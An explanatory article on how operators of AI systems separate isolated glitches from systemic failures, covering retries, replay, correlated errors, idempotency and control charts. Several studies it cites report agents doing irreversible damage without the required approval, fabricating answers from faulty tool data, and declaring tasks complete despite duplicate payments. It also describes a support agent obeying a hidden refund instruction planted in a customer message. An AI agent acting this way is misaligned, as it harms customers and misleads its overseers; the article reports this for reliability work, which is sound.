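# Retry or shut down: how operators of AI systems tell isolated glitches from systemic failures

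## What separates an isolated glitch from a systemic failure?

Every AI system in regular use sometimes produces a bad output, such as a chatbot inventing a fact or a software agent issuing a refund that the shop's policy forbids. Its operator, the organisation that runs it, then has to choose whether to retry the request, look for a cause or switch the system off. The right choice depends on what caused the bad output and whether that cause will produce more of them. The operator can seldom tell either from one output alone.

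On 20 February 2024, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT began answering some users in gibberish. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) reproduced a reply that contained the words "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth", and Gizmodo quoted a user whose answers began normally and then became incoherent. One fault in the code that ran the model caused all of these replies, though anyone who saw only one could reasonably have taken it for an isolated glitch. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains that an update meant as an improvement introduced a bug into the step where the model picks the numbers that stand for pieces of text. The inference kernels, small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), returned wrong results in certain GPU configurations. The fault would have kept producing nonsense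 until someone repaired it.

An anomaly is any output or action that departs from what the operator expects. It is an isolated glitch if its cause is not expected to produce more failures than the operator has agreed to accept. A systemic failure is a fault, in the model or in the system around it, that will keep producing failures at an unacceptable rate or severity. Because both definitions depend on future failures and on a limit that somebody has to set, an operator can't tell a glitch from a systemic failure by how strange the output is. Gibberish can be a glitch, while a fluent, plausible answer that is slightly wrong can be a sign of a systemic failure.

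### Where a fault can lie

A deployed AI system has several layers. The model's weights are the numbers set during training, and a flaw in them is present wherever the model runs. The system prompt is the set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Many systems also retrieve documents, such as a returns policy, and add them to the request. Many let the model call tools such as a customer database, a payment service or a web search. Serving software groups incoming requests, runs the model and sends back the text, and every layer depends on the underlying hardware.

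Faults in different layers of a system can look the same. ChatGPT's gibberish came from software, but Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, describe worn-out GPUs at Microsoft that also produced gibberish. Sometimes a processor miscalculates without raising an error, so the wrong answer is the only sign of the fault. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that Google, Meta and Alibaba have observed it at scale, and that it caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions during the training of Meta's Llama 3 model.

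Chen and colleagues sorted the severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 by root cause. Infrastructure accounted for 27.2%, configuration for 24.5%, code bugs for 21.5%, customers' misuse of the service for 14.1% and staff errors for 12.7%. The models' weights were not among the five causes. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 385 faults from 40 open-source projects for building AI agents, which are systems that plan and act through tools. The largest group was 155 faults in infrastructure, such as software dependencies. Another 86 were in reasoning and control, and more than half of those involved the interface between the agent software and the model, such as a wrong model setting.

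These figures probably understate faults in the weights, because both sources favour problems that engineers can patch. Chen and colleagues used cloud engineers' database of service incidents, and Shah and colleagues used bug reports and repairs in public code. Even so, the figures show that a bad output is weak evidence of a bad model.

### Why the same request gives different answers

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then usually draws a token at random in proportion to those probabilities, a procedure known as sampling. If z is a token's score, its probability is

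p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support agent handling a refund, with four possible next steps scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 63.7%, escalates the case to a human with 20.2%, asks a clarifying question with 14.2% and denies the request with 1.9%. If denial is the wrong action, about 19 of every 1,000 identical requests will end badly even though nothing has broken. That number rises to about 79 at a temperature of 2 and falls to about one at 0.5. The scores and the temperature determine how many customers are denied in the long run, but which customers are denied is random. A single draw also matters more in an agent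 than in a chatbot, because it can change the tool calls that follow, each of which builds on the last.

AI models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the highest-scoring token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The answers varied because the server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded, and a rounding difference can swap two tokens with almost equal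 scores. When the team replaced the GPU kernels with versions unaffected by batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still treats this variation as an obstacle to testing.

Hydari and Iqbal add that a repeated request often differs from the original, because the retrieved documents, the database or the time may have changed.

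Everyone who uses a given model version runs the same weights, so a flaw in the weights is present for all of them, even though sampling scatters the resulting failures among users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that faults in one model can spread to every application built on it, and *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with financial regulation, points out that all the firms relying on that model would be affected at once. If a flaw spoils one request in 10,000, a person who sends 20 requests a day will meet it about once in 500 days and dismiss it. A provider (the organisation that supplies the model) that handles ten million requests a day will cause 1,000 such failures daily.

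### Four cases

Imagine a retailer whose support assistant answers 10,000 questions a day. The retailer accepts up to 50 wrong answers a day, or 0.5%.

If an assistant gives about 10,000 answers a day and has a long-run error rate of 0.3%, it will give about 30 wrong answers on an average day, and between 19 and 41 on most days because of random variation. A wrong answer that occurs by chance within this accepted error rate is an isolated glitch, and investigating each one would mostly waste time.

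Now suppose the error rate has been 2% since launch, so the assistant gives about 200 wrong answers a day. The system is unacceptable even though nothing has changed or broken, so an alarm for change cannot detect the problem. Let p be the baseline, the error rate measured while the retailer judged the assistant to be working normally; let x be today's rate; and let a be the highest rate the retailer accepts. The alarm fires when x moves further from p than chance would explain (statisticians call the edge of that margin a control limit), regardless of a. If p is 2% and x stays near 2%, the alarm will not fire, apart from a rare false alarm. The retailer can detect the problem only by comparing p directly with a.

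*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops on monitoring that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025. Among the things participants said they lacked were baselines and the "deviation thresholds" that should trigger a review. Such thresholds would help a good deal with systems that get worse, but not with a system that was bad from the start.

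Such alarms exist to catch a system that has changed. The assistant had an error rate of 0.3%, but after someone altered the system it gives 150 wrong answers a day. ChatGPT's failure in February 2024 was of this kind. The retailer may not have made the change itself, because providers may put a new version of a model behind the same name without announcing it, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. An operator who rents a model can therefore have a changed system and find no record of the change in its own log.

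The last case is a failure with a local cause. Suppose one document, the returns policy for a single brand of kettle, has become corrupted, and the six customers who ask about that kettle each day all get a wrong answer. The daily total of failures rises from about 30 to about 36, which looks normal and is still under the limit of 50. An operator who checks only the total would call this a glitch, even though the assistant fails on every question about that kettle. Retrying will not help, because each attempt fetches the same corrupted document. To detect a fault like this, the retailer has to count failures by product or by document, and set an acceptable rate for each group as well as overall.

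### Common causes and special causes

Manufacturers faced this problem long before software operators did. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, distinguished two kinds of variation in manufactured goods. W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who brought Shewhart's ideas into management, named them common-cause and special-cause variation. Common-cause variation is the ordinary fluctuation of a stable process. Special-cause variation comes from a change in the process or from outside interference.

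| Case | Kind of variation | Does an alarm for change fire? | What reduces the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance failure within the accepted rate | Common-cause | No, apart from false alarms | Redesign, if it is worth the cost |
| Stable system with an unacceptable rate | Common-cause | No, apart from false alarms | Redesign |
| System that has changed | Special-cause | Yes, if the change is large enough | Finding and reversing the change |
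| Local cause | Special-cause | Only if the operator counts the affected group separately | Repairing the faulty part |

Deming (1972), in *Report to Management*, called common causes "faults of the system" that "stay there until removed by management", so the label "common-cause" makes management responsible for the fix, even though it sounds like an excuse. Lean Blog's *Two Kinds of Mistakes* (2025) applies the same rule to a process that produces defects every day within a steady range, where the remedy is to improve the process. For an AI system, that means changing the model, rewriting the prompt, lowering the temperature, adding a check before the agent acts, or narrowing the job. Urging the reviewers who catch the errors to be more careful doesn't change how often the system makes them.

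Deming also warned against the reverse mistake, treating ordinary variation as though it had a special cause. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), Deming argued that confronting a worker with a single defective item is costly and demoralising when the process is stable, because the fault lies in the system. An operator makes a similar mistake by rewriting the system prompt after every bad answer. Each edit responds to one random draw and may disturb a thousand answers that were fine. The result, according to Deming's report to management, is more variation and higher cost.

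The distinction between the two kinds of cause also applies to AI systems, but telling them apart accurately is harder there than in a factory. Deming claimed that simple statistical methods could do it with "almost unerring accuracy". That was a consultant's judgement from experience, and it assumed that somebody was counting the defects. A factory can measure a bolt with a gauge, but many operators of AI systems have no comparable measure. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops complained of lacking reliable reference answers against which to score their systems' output.

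### The possible responses

The response does not have to wait for the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues found that code bugs caused 21.5% of Microsoft's severe incidents but that code changes resolved only 7.6%, because engineers under time pressure preferred quicker measures such as returning to an earlier version. From the lightest to the heaviest, an operator can:

- retry, running the failed request again to get a usable result;
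- replay, running it many times under recorded conditions to estimate how often it fails;
- escalate, passing the failure to people with the authority to investigate, restrict or stop the system;
- restrict, for example by disabling one tool or feature while the rest keeps running;
- roll back to an earlier version of the model, prompt or software;
- shut the system down.

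## What can a retry show, and when is it safe?

An operator can learn something about the cause of a failure by retrying the request, because a request that keeps failing probably has a lasting fault. One retry is weak evidence either way, though, and retrying a request that moves money or deletes data can itself do damage.

### Replaying a failure

Suppose a support assistant tells a customer that a kettle can't be returned when it can. The operator retries once and gets the right answer. This is very likely if the request fails 2% of the time, but it would still happen 40% of the time if the request fails 60% of the time. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to replay the request, perhaps 20 or 50 times, and count the failures. The operator leaves the original failure out of the count because it is the reason they picked this request, so including it would make the failure rate look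 too high.

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often a single run fails to reveal that a model can do irreversible damage. Nine models attempted each of 20 office tasks 8 to 32 times in a simulated business system, and a program compared the database before and after each run to detect such damage. In one task, an agent was supposed to wait for a board's approval before making a change. No model did damage on every run of any task. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage during development, a single run did no damage 80% of the time. The most capable model did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so a single test of that task would have missed the problem 84% of the time.

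A replay has to recreate the conditions of the failure, which is possible only if the operator logged them at the time. The log needs:

- the model version, its sampling settings and the version of the surrounding code;
- the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the whole conversation;
- the text of every retrieved document, not just a link to it;
- every tool call and its result, with times and order.

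*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for exactly reconstructing a run of several cooperating agents. First, the task, starting state, code and configuration must stay fixed. Second, the program must always take the same next step from the same state and input. Third, the log must hold every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state. Fourth, the software must confirm that a request matches the recorded one before it returns the recorded result. The model need not be deterministic, because its responses come from the recording. To estimate a failure rate, the operator instead supplies the recorded inputs and lets the model generate a new response each time. Tools should still return recorded results or act on a sandbox copy, because replaying a refund 50 times would otherwise issue 50 refunds.

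An operator who rents a model can't record everything that affects its output. The bug behind ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024 affected only certain GPU configurations, so a replay on other machines would not have reproduced the problem. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a tool for tracing agents' failures, therefore reports how often a replayed model repeats its recorded action, since it may not always do so.

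Differences between two runs are also poor evidence of a fault. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on multi-step tasks and found that two runs with no injected fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Comparing exact text can mislead. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of rebuilding failed runs and found a large difference under exact text matching, which mostly vanished when the comparison used the resulting database instead. For a refund agent, the operator should compare the refunds and ignore the wording of the messages.

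### Changing one layer at a time

Once a replay reproduces the failure often enough, the operator can find its source by changing one layer and holding the rest fixed. If the kettle question fails in 20 of 20 replays with the recorded returns policy, and in none of 20 with a corrected copy, the policy document is at fault. The operator can test the model version, the system prompt, the tool results or the server in the same way.

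Detecting a smaller difference takes more runs. Suppose the request fails in 3 of 20 replays with the old prompt and in none of 20 with a new one. If the prompt made no difference, all three failures would still fall among the old prompt's runs about 12% of the time. An operator who stops there may ship a new prompt that doesn't fix the problem.

*Chronicle* (2026) automates the method for agents. It runs new code at chosen points of a recorded run and replays everything else from the recording, so a developer can check whether one change fixes the failure. The replay can stay in the test suite to catch the same failure if it recurs. The benchmark had only six recorded failures, enough to show that the technique works but not how often it would help.

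In a long agent run, the operator also has to find the step that went wrong, which is often earlier than the step that did the harm. Shah gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, and then calls the payment tool, which only carries out that decision. Shah's tool goes back to each step in turn, lets the model choose again, runs the rest of the task many times, and records how often it ends badly. It identifies the faulty step as the last one at which a fresh choice still changes the outcome. This method worked in Shah's tests on artificial cases with known causes. Asking a language model to find the faulty step by reading the transcript works poorly, with a best accuracy of about 14% on a standard benchmark, according to Shah.

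Retries should vary the input as well as the layers. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school arithmetic problems by changing names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a small open model's failures came from versions with the fraction 2/7. The model would calculate 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Replaying one such question would show that the model often fails on it, but not why. Swapping 2/7 for another fraction would expose the trigger.

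### What clean replays rule out

If a request fails with probability p, the chance of n clean replays in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean replays. For more than about 30 replays, this bound is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Twenty clean replays therefore still allow a failure rate of up to about 15% (exactly 13.9%). Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean replays, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Few operators will run that many for one complaint. Twenty replays can expose a request that usually fails, but a request that fails 2% of the time will pass all 20 about two times in three.

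The rule also assumes that the replays are independent draws from the conditions that produced the failure. If all 20 run on a healthy server and the fault is on another, the bound applies only to the healthy server.

### How many outputs did anyone check?

Replays concern one request. Whether a failure points to a fault across the system depends on how many other outputs someone has checked.

Suppose an assistant normally spoils 1 output in 100,000, and that a certain kind of fault would spoil 1 in 200. From past experience the operator puts the chance that such a fault is present at 2%, which is odds of 0.0204 to 1. Staff check n outputs and find k bad ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

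new odds = 0.0204 × (0.005 / 0.00001)^k × (0.995 / 0.99999)^(n − k)

Each bad output multiplies the odds of a fault by 500, and each good one reduces them by about half a percent. With one bad output in 1,000, the 999 good ones together multiply the odds by 0.0068. The new odds are 0.0204 × 500 × 0.0068 = 0.069, a probability of about 6%. A second bad output multiplies the odds by 500 again, which raises the probability to about 97%.

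One failure counts for so little here because the fault would have produced about five in 1,000 outputs. The fewer outputs staff have checked, the more a single failure means:

| Outputs checked | Chance of the fault after one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 46% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 97% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 19% |

Only outputs that someone has examined count as evidence. If the assistant served 1,000 answers and staff read 100 of them, one failure among those 100 means an 86% chance of a fault. An operator who counts the 900 unread answers as good will put that chance at 6%. A customer's complaint is hard to use because nobody knows how many other customers looked closely at their answers.

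These probabilities also depend on which faults the operator considers. A milder fault that spoils 1 output in 1,000 fits one failure in 1,000 much better, and with the same 2% starting chance its probability would rise to about 43%. An operator who considered only the severe fault would miss it. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Two failures are weaker evidence if both customers asked about the same kettle, or if both came from replays of one request, than if they were unrelated.

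### How far retries reduce failures

A retry can fix failures that happen by chance. Suppose 1% of requests always fail, for instance because of a corrupted document, and each attempt at the other 99% has a 4% chance of failing at random. After k attempts, the share of requests still failing is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04^k.

| Attempts allowed | Requests still failing | Forecast if every attempt were independent | Remaining failures that are permanent |
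|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.96% | 4.96% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.16% | 0.25% | 86% |
| 3 | 1.01% | 0.012% | 99% |

An engineer who sees a 4.96% failure rate and assumes that attempts are independent will expect three attempts to leave about 1 failure in 8,000. The real figure is about 1 in 100, and further retries will not lower it. Retries also help with diagnosis. As the last column shows, a request that has failed three times almost certainly has a lasting cause and should be investigated.

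Real tasks tend to split into those a model nearly always fails and those it nearly never fails. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found this pattern after giving 16 models 99 programming problems five times each. *AOI* (2026), on AI diagnosis of faults in cloud systems, reports that 31.4% of tasks succeeded in one run, and that 51.2% succeeded at least once in two runs, 58.1% in three and 66.3% in five. The second run brought most of the gain. If every run had the same independent 31.4% chance of success, five runs would have solved about 85% of tasks. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a plain retry succeeded after 29.8% of a code-repair agent's 181 failed first attempts.

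### Errors that models share

If a request always fails on one model, the operator can send it to another. This helps only to the extent that the two models fail on different requests, and models from different makers share more failures than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. At the 60% rate, an operator who treats agreement between two models as confirmation would miss most of the cases in which both are wrong.

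Two papers from 2026 also found that different models tend to make the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

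Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows why correlations between pairs of models are not enough to judge a backup. If all the models in a pool are wrong on the same fraction β of requests, no method of choosing among their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of requests. All 67 models tested were wrong on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from just 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

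A backup can still be worth having. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Coding agents wrote 48 programs to one specification for a missile-launch decision, and each was run on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Yet a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. Voting probably did better here than on Colombian law because each program failed so rarely that the other two usually outvoted it. An operator choosing a backup should test it on the requests that the main model got wrong, since its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how it will handle them.

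### Agents that have to notice a failure first

Agents often decide for themselves whether to retry mid-task, without asking anyone. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) matches the response to the error. If a service is briefly unavailable, the agent should repeat the call. If the error message identifies a wrong value, the agent should correct it and call again. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. A missing file has no single right response. Models often choose badly. After a temporary error, five of the six open models in one comparison repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

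An agent can't respond to an error it doesn't notice. Kraishan injected faults into tools and found that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% overstates how often they detected the wrong value.

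Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faulty tools. Depending on the model, the agents reached the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 6% to 26%. Incomplete data did the most harm. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the true $48,750. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Adding a second model to check the final answer against the tools' output, partly with ordinary code, raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabricated ones from 17.3% to 10.8%.

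More retries would not have fixed those cases, because the data in that experiment came back damaged every time. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found the same limit with out-of-date data. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%, but its success with out-of-date data stayed at 3 or 4 cases in 10.

### Actions that happen twice

A timeout means the caller stopped waiting, but the action may still have gone through. If an agent asks a payment service to charge a card and hears nothing, a retry may charge the customer again. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from such faults, describes a standard retry loop charging a customer twice in this way.

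Making an operation idempotent makes it safe to repeat, because running it many times then has the same effect as running it once. Deleting record 512 is idempotent because nothing is left to remove the second time, but deleting the oldest record in a table isn't, because each repeat removes another record. Payments are not naturally idempotent, so payment services let the caller attach an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. The service stores the key with the result, and if the key arrives again, it returns the stored result without charging the card again.

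*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window into a short code that is always the same for the same inputs. A retry that falls into the next window gets a new key and is no longer protected against being carried out twice, while two genuine, identical purchases in the same window look like one purchase.

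Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes involving payments, emails, posts and similar actions. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the most capable models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for two weaker models. When the original request was still on its way, the most capable models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes.

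Li proves that better reasoning can't solve that last problem. Suppose a payment request has either vanished or been queued and will go through in ten minutes. The agent checks and finds no payment in both cases, so if it would pay again in the first, it must also pay again in the second. Waiting before checking helps only if someone knows how long a request can stay in transit. When Li let delays run from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour still produced duplicates in 16% of episodes.

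When every action accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, because the agents used keys without being told to. Most of the remaining duplicates came from first attempts sent without a key, and a few came from agents that made up a new key for the retry. An operator can prevent the second kind by saving the exact tool call and resending it with its original key. Running the model again is riskier, because the newly sampled decision may have a different amount or action.

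Where keys are unavailable, having the agent ask a person was often safer than having it look up the action. Agents duplicated about 30% of the actions they could look up, because they trusted out-of-date results, but 13% of those they couldn't, because they usually asked the human operator instead. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent declared the task complete, so its own report gave little warning.

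### Retries that overload a service

Retries can also turn a small shortage of capacity into an outage. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second but receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which are retried a second later on top of the next 10,100. It then rejects 200, then 300, and uses more and more of its resources to reject requests. Eventually it may crash and shift its load to other servers. Cutting new requests to 9,000 a second may not be enough to fix the problem, because the retries continue.

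Retries multiply the load when several layers of a system each retry. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives the example of a request that passes through five services, each of which tries three times. If the database at the bottom starts to fail, it receives 3^5, or 243, times its normal load. An agent can add another layer if it retries a tool whose software already retries.

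To retry safely, a caller usually waits longer after each failure, typically doubling the delay, and adds a random amount so that thousands of callers don't return at the same moment. It also gives up after a few attempts or a set time. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends this limit to keep backlogs from prolonging an outage. Only one layer of the system should retry. Google also suggests a retry limit for the whole server, such as 60 a minute, beyond which failed requests aren't retried.

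A circuit breaker goes further and stops all calls to a service once its errors pass a threshold. Amazon Builders' Library warns that breakers are hard to test and can lengthen recovery, and favors a limited allowance of retries that refills at a fixed rate. An ordinary breaker can also miss failures in AI systems, because it counts error messages and timeouts but records a fluent wrong answer as a success. To stop an assistant that has started giving bad refunds, the breaker has to count failures found by checking the content of the assistant's responses.

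Default retry settings can also cause duplicate actions. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes automatic retries, with delays and a quota, as the standard mode of its software development kits. The quota helps prevent the service from being overloaded, but it doesn't stop a retry from charging a customer twice. When Li added hidden automatic retries modelled on common defaults, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated actions before the model saw any error.

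### Failures that a retry hides

A successful retry gives the user a good answer but can remove the first failure from the operator's statistics. Take the system in which 1% of requests always fail, the rest fail at random on 4% of attempts, and each request gets up to three attempts. If a faulty update raises the random failure rate from 4% to 16%, first-attempt failures more than triple, from 5.0% to 16.8%, but the failures that users see rise only from 1.0% to 1.4%. An operator who counts only final results might mistake that rise for an ordinary fluctuation while paying for many more model calls.

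*UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well language models produce random samples, shows how often retries can hide failures. Its software discards malformed outputs and retries up to five times. On one group of tasks, a small Llama model needed at least one retry in 68.6% of calls, while the strongest models needed almost none. The scores cover only valid samples, so the benchmark reports retry rates separately.

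An operator can log every attempt under one request number, with its error and output, and track the first-attempt failure rate separately. The log has to include retries made by agents and inside software development kits. Otherwise, a request that fails and then succeeds on a retry looks like a single slow success.

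## How do control charts tell a real shift from ordinary variation?

A control chart plots a failure rate over time against limits calculated from the baseline. The operator investigates when the rate crosses a limit or forms another pattern that a stable process would rarely produce.

Suppose a support assistant normally fails on 2% of its outputs, and staff judge 1,000 outputs each day. An update then raises the rate to 2.6%, so staff find about 26 failures a day instead of 20. A stable 2% failure rate also produces 26 or more failures on about one day in nine, so staff could not recognise the fault from one such day.

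### Limits at three standard deviations

If outputs fail independently with probability p, the number of failures among n outputs has mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing by n gives a daily failure rate with mean p and standard deviation

σ = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Walter Shewhart sketched the first modern control chart in a memorandum in 1924. The usual version has limits three standard deviations either side of the mean. For a failure rate, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives them as

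upper limit = p + 3√(p(1 − p) / n)

lower limit = p − 3√(p(1 − p) / n)

In the example, σ is 0.44 percentage points, so the limits are 3.33% and 0.67%. The alarm goes off on any day with 34 or more failures, or six or fewer.

Placing the limits three standard deviations from the mean is a convention that keeps false alarms rare. In a normal distribution, only 0.27% of values fall farther out than that. If the probability of a false alarm on any day is q, the average wait for one is 1/q days. Statisticians call this wait the average run length, and the NIST statistics handbook *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* gives it as 371 points for a chart of this kind.

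Failure counts don't quite follow a normal distribution, because they have a longer tail on the high side. In the example, the exact binomial probability of a false alarm is 0.24% at the upper limit, or about one every 411 days, and 0.02% at the lower limit. The normal approximation gets worse as counts get smaller. In an example from NIST, a process averages 0.8 failures per sample, and chance alone breaches the upper limit 0.9% of the time instead of the intended 0.1%. An operator who counts failures separately for each product, to catch something like a corrupted returns policy, will often have counts that small.

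After the update, each day has a 7.2% chance of reaching 34 failures. The average wait for an alarm is therefore 1/0.072, or about 14 days, during which staff find about 83 more failures than at the old rate. The wait varies a lot, and in about one case in ten there would still be no alarm after 30 days.

Judging more outputs each day shortens the wait for the chart to signal a shift, because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number judged. With 5,000 judged outputs a day, the upper limit falls to 2.59%, and a system with a 2.6% failure rate crosses it about every second day.

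All these figures assume the operator knows the baseline exactly, but in practice the operator estimates it. NIST warns that limits based on a small amount of data can behave quite differently from what theory predicts. Ten days of judging in the example would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, so the operator has about a one-in-six chance of estimating the baseline at 1.86% or less. An estimate of 1.86% would put the upper limit at 3.14%, and false alarms would come about once in 133 days instead of once in 411.

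### Run rules

A Shewhart chart looks at one day at a time, so it ignores the fact that yesterday was also rather bad. Engineers at Western Electric, the American telephone manufacturer, added rules that look for runs. On the high side, they raise an alarm when:

- one point is more than three standard deviations above the mean;
- two of the last three points are more than two above it;
- four of the last five are more than one above it;
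- eight points in a row are above the mean.

The same rules apply below the mean. In the example, a day counts towards the four-out-of-five rule if it has 25 or more failures. After the update, 61% of days meet that threshold, so any five consecutive days have a 35% chance of triggering the rule.

Adding the Western Electric rules to a control chart causes more false alarms. NIST reports that a stable process then averages about 92 points between false alarms, down from 371, and that some users respond by taking the extra alarms less seriously. An operator with 50 charts, one per product, would get a false alarm roughly every second day if each chart gained one point a day.

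### Deriving the cumulative sum

Run rules use only whether each point is above a line. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, also uses how far above the line each point is. Its formula comes from measuring how much better one explanation fits the data than another.

Let p₀ be the baseline rate of 2% and p₁ the rate that the operator wants to detect, here 2.6%. If a day has x failures among n judged outputs, the likelihood ratio compares the probability of that result under p₁ with its probability under p₀:

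LR = (p₁/p₀)^x × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − x)

Every failure multiplies the ratio by 0.026/0.02, which is 1.3, and every good output multiplies it by 0.974/0.98, or about 0.994. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log LR = 0.2624x − 0.00614(n − x)

With n = 1,000, this simplifies to 0.2685 × (x − 22.87). The constant 0.2685 only sets the scale, so the operator can drop it and add x − 22.87 to a running total each day. A day is evidence for the higher rate if it has 23 or more failures, and evidence against it otherwise.

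A plain running total would have a flaw. Months of normal operation would push it far below zero, and a new fault would have to cancel all of that before the total looked unusual. The CUSUM therefore returns to zero whenever it would go negative:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 22.87)

The CUSUM chart raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. A threshold of about 16 gives one false alarm in roughly 400 days, about the same rate as the Shewhart chart's upper limit. Suppose there are 27, 24, 29, 25 and 30 failures in the five days after the update. None reaches 34, so the Shewhart chart raises no alarm. On the CUSUM chart, S rises to 4.1, 5.3, 11.4, 13.5 and 20.7, passing the threshold of 16 on the fifth day.

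On average, this CUSUM detects the rise in a little under six days, compared with 14 for the Shewhart chart, and staff find about 34 extra failures before detection instead of 83. Both charts use the same counts.

The value subtracted each day, 22.87, is almost exactly halfway between 20 and 26. Bourazas (2026) states in *Statistical Process Control* that the general rule for normally distributed measurements is to subtract half the shift to be detected. With that choice, no other chart with the same average time between false alarms detects that shift faster. This guarantee covers only the shift the operator chose. Subtracting a smaller value makes the chart better suited to smaller shifts but slower to detect large ones.

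A CUSUM also helps with diagnosis. The last day S was zero is a rough estimate of when the fault began, and the operator can compare that date with a list of recent updates.

### Weighted averages

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent days more weight than old ones. If x_t is now the day's failure rate and λ is a number between 0 and 1, then

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1)

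where z starts at the baseline. Its limits are

p ± Lσ√( (λ/(2 − λ)) × (1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)) )

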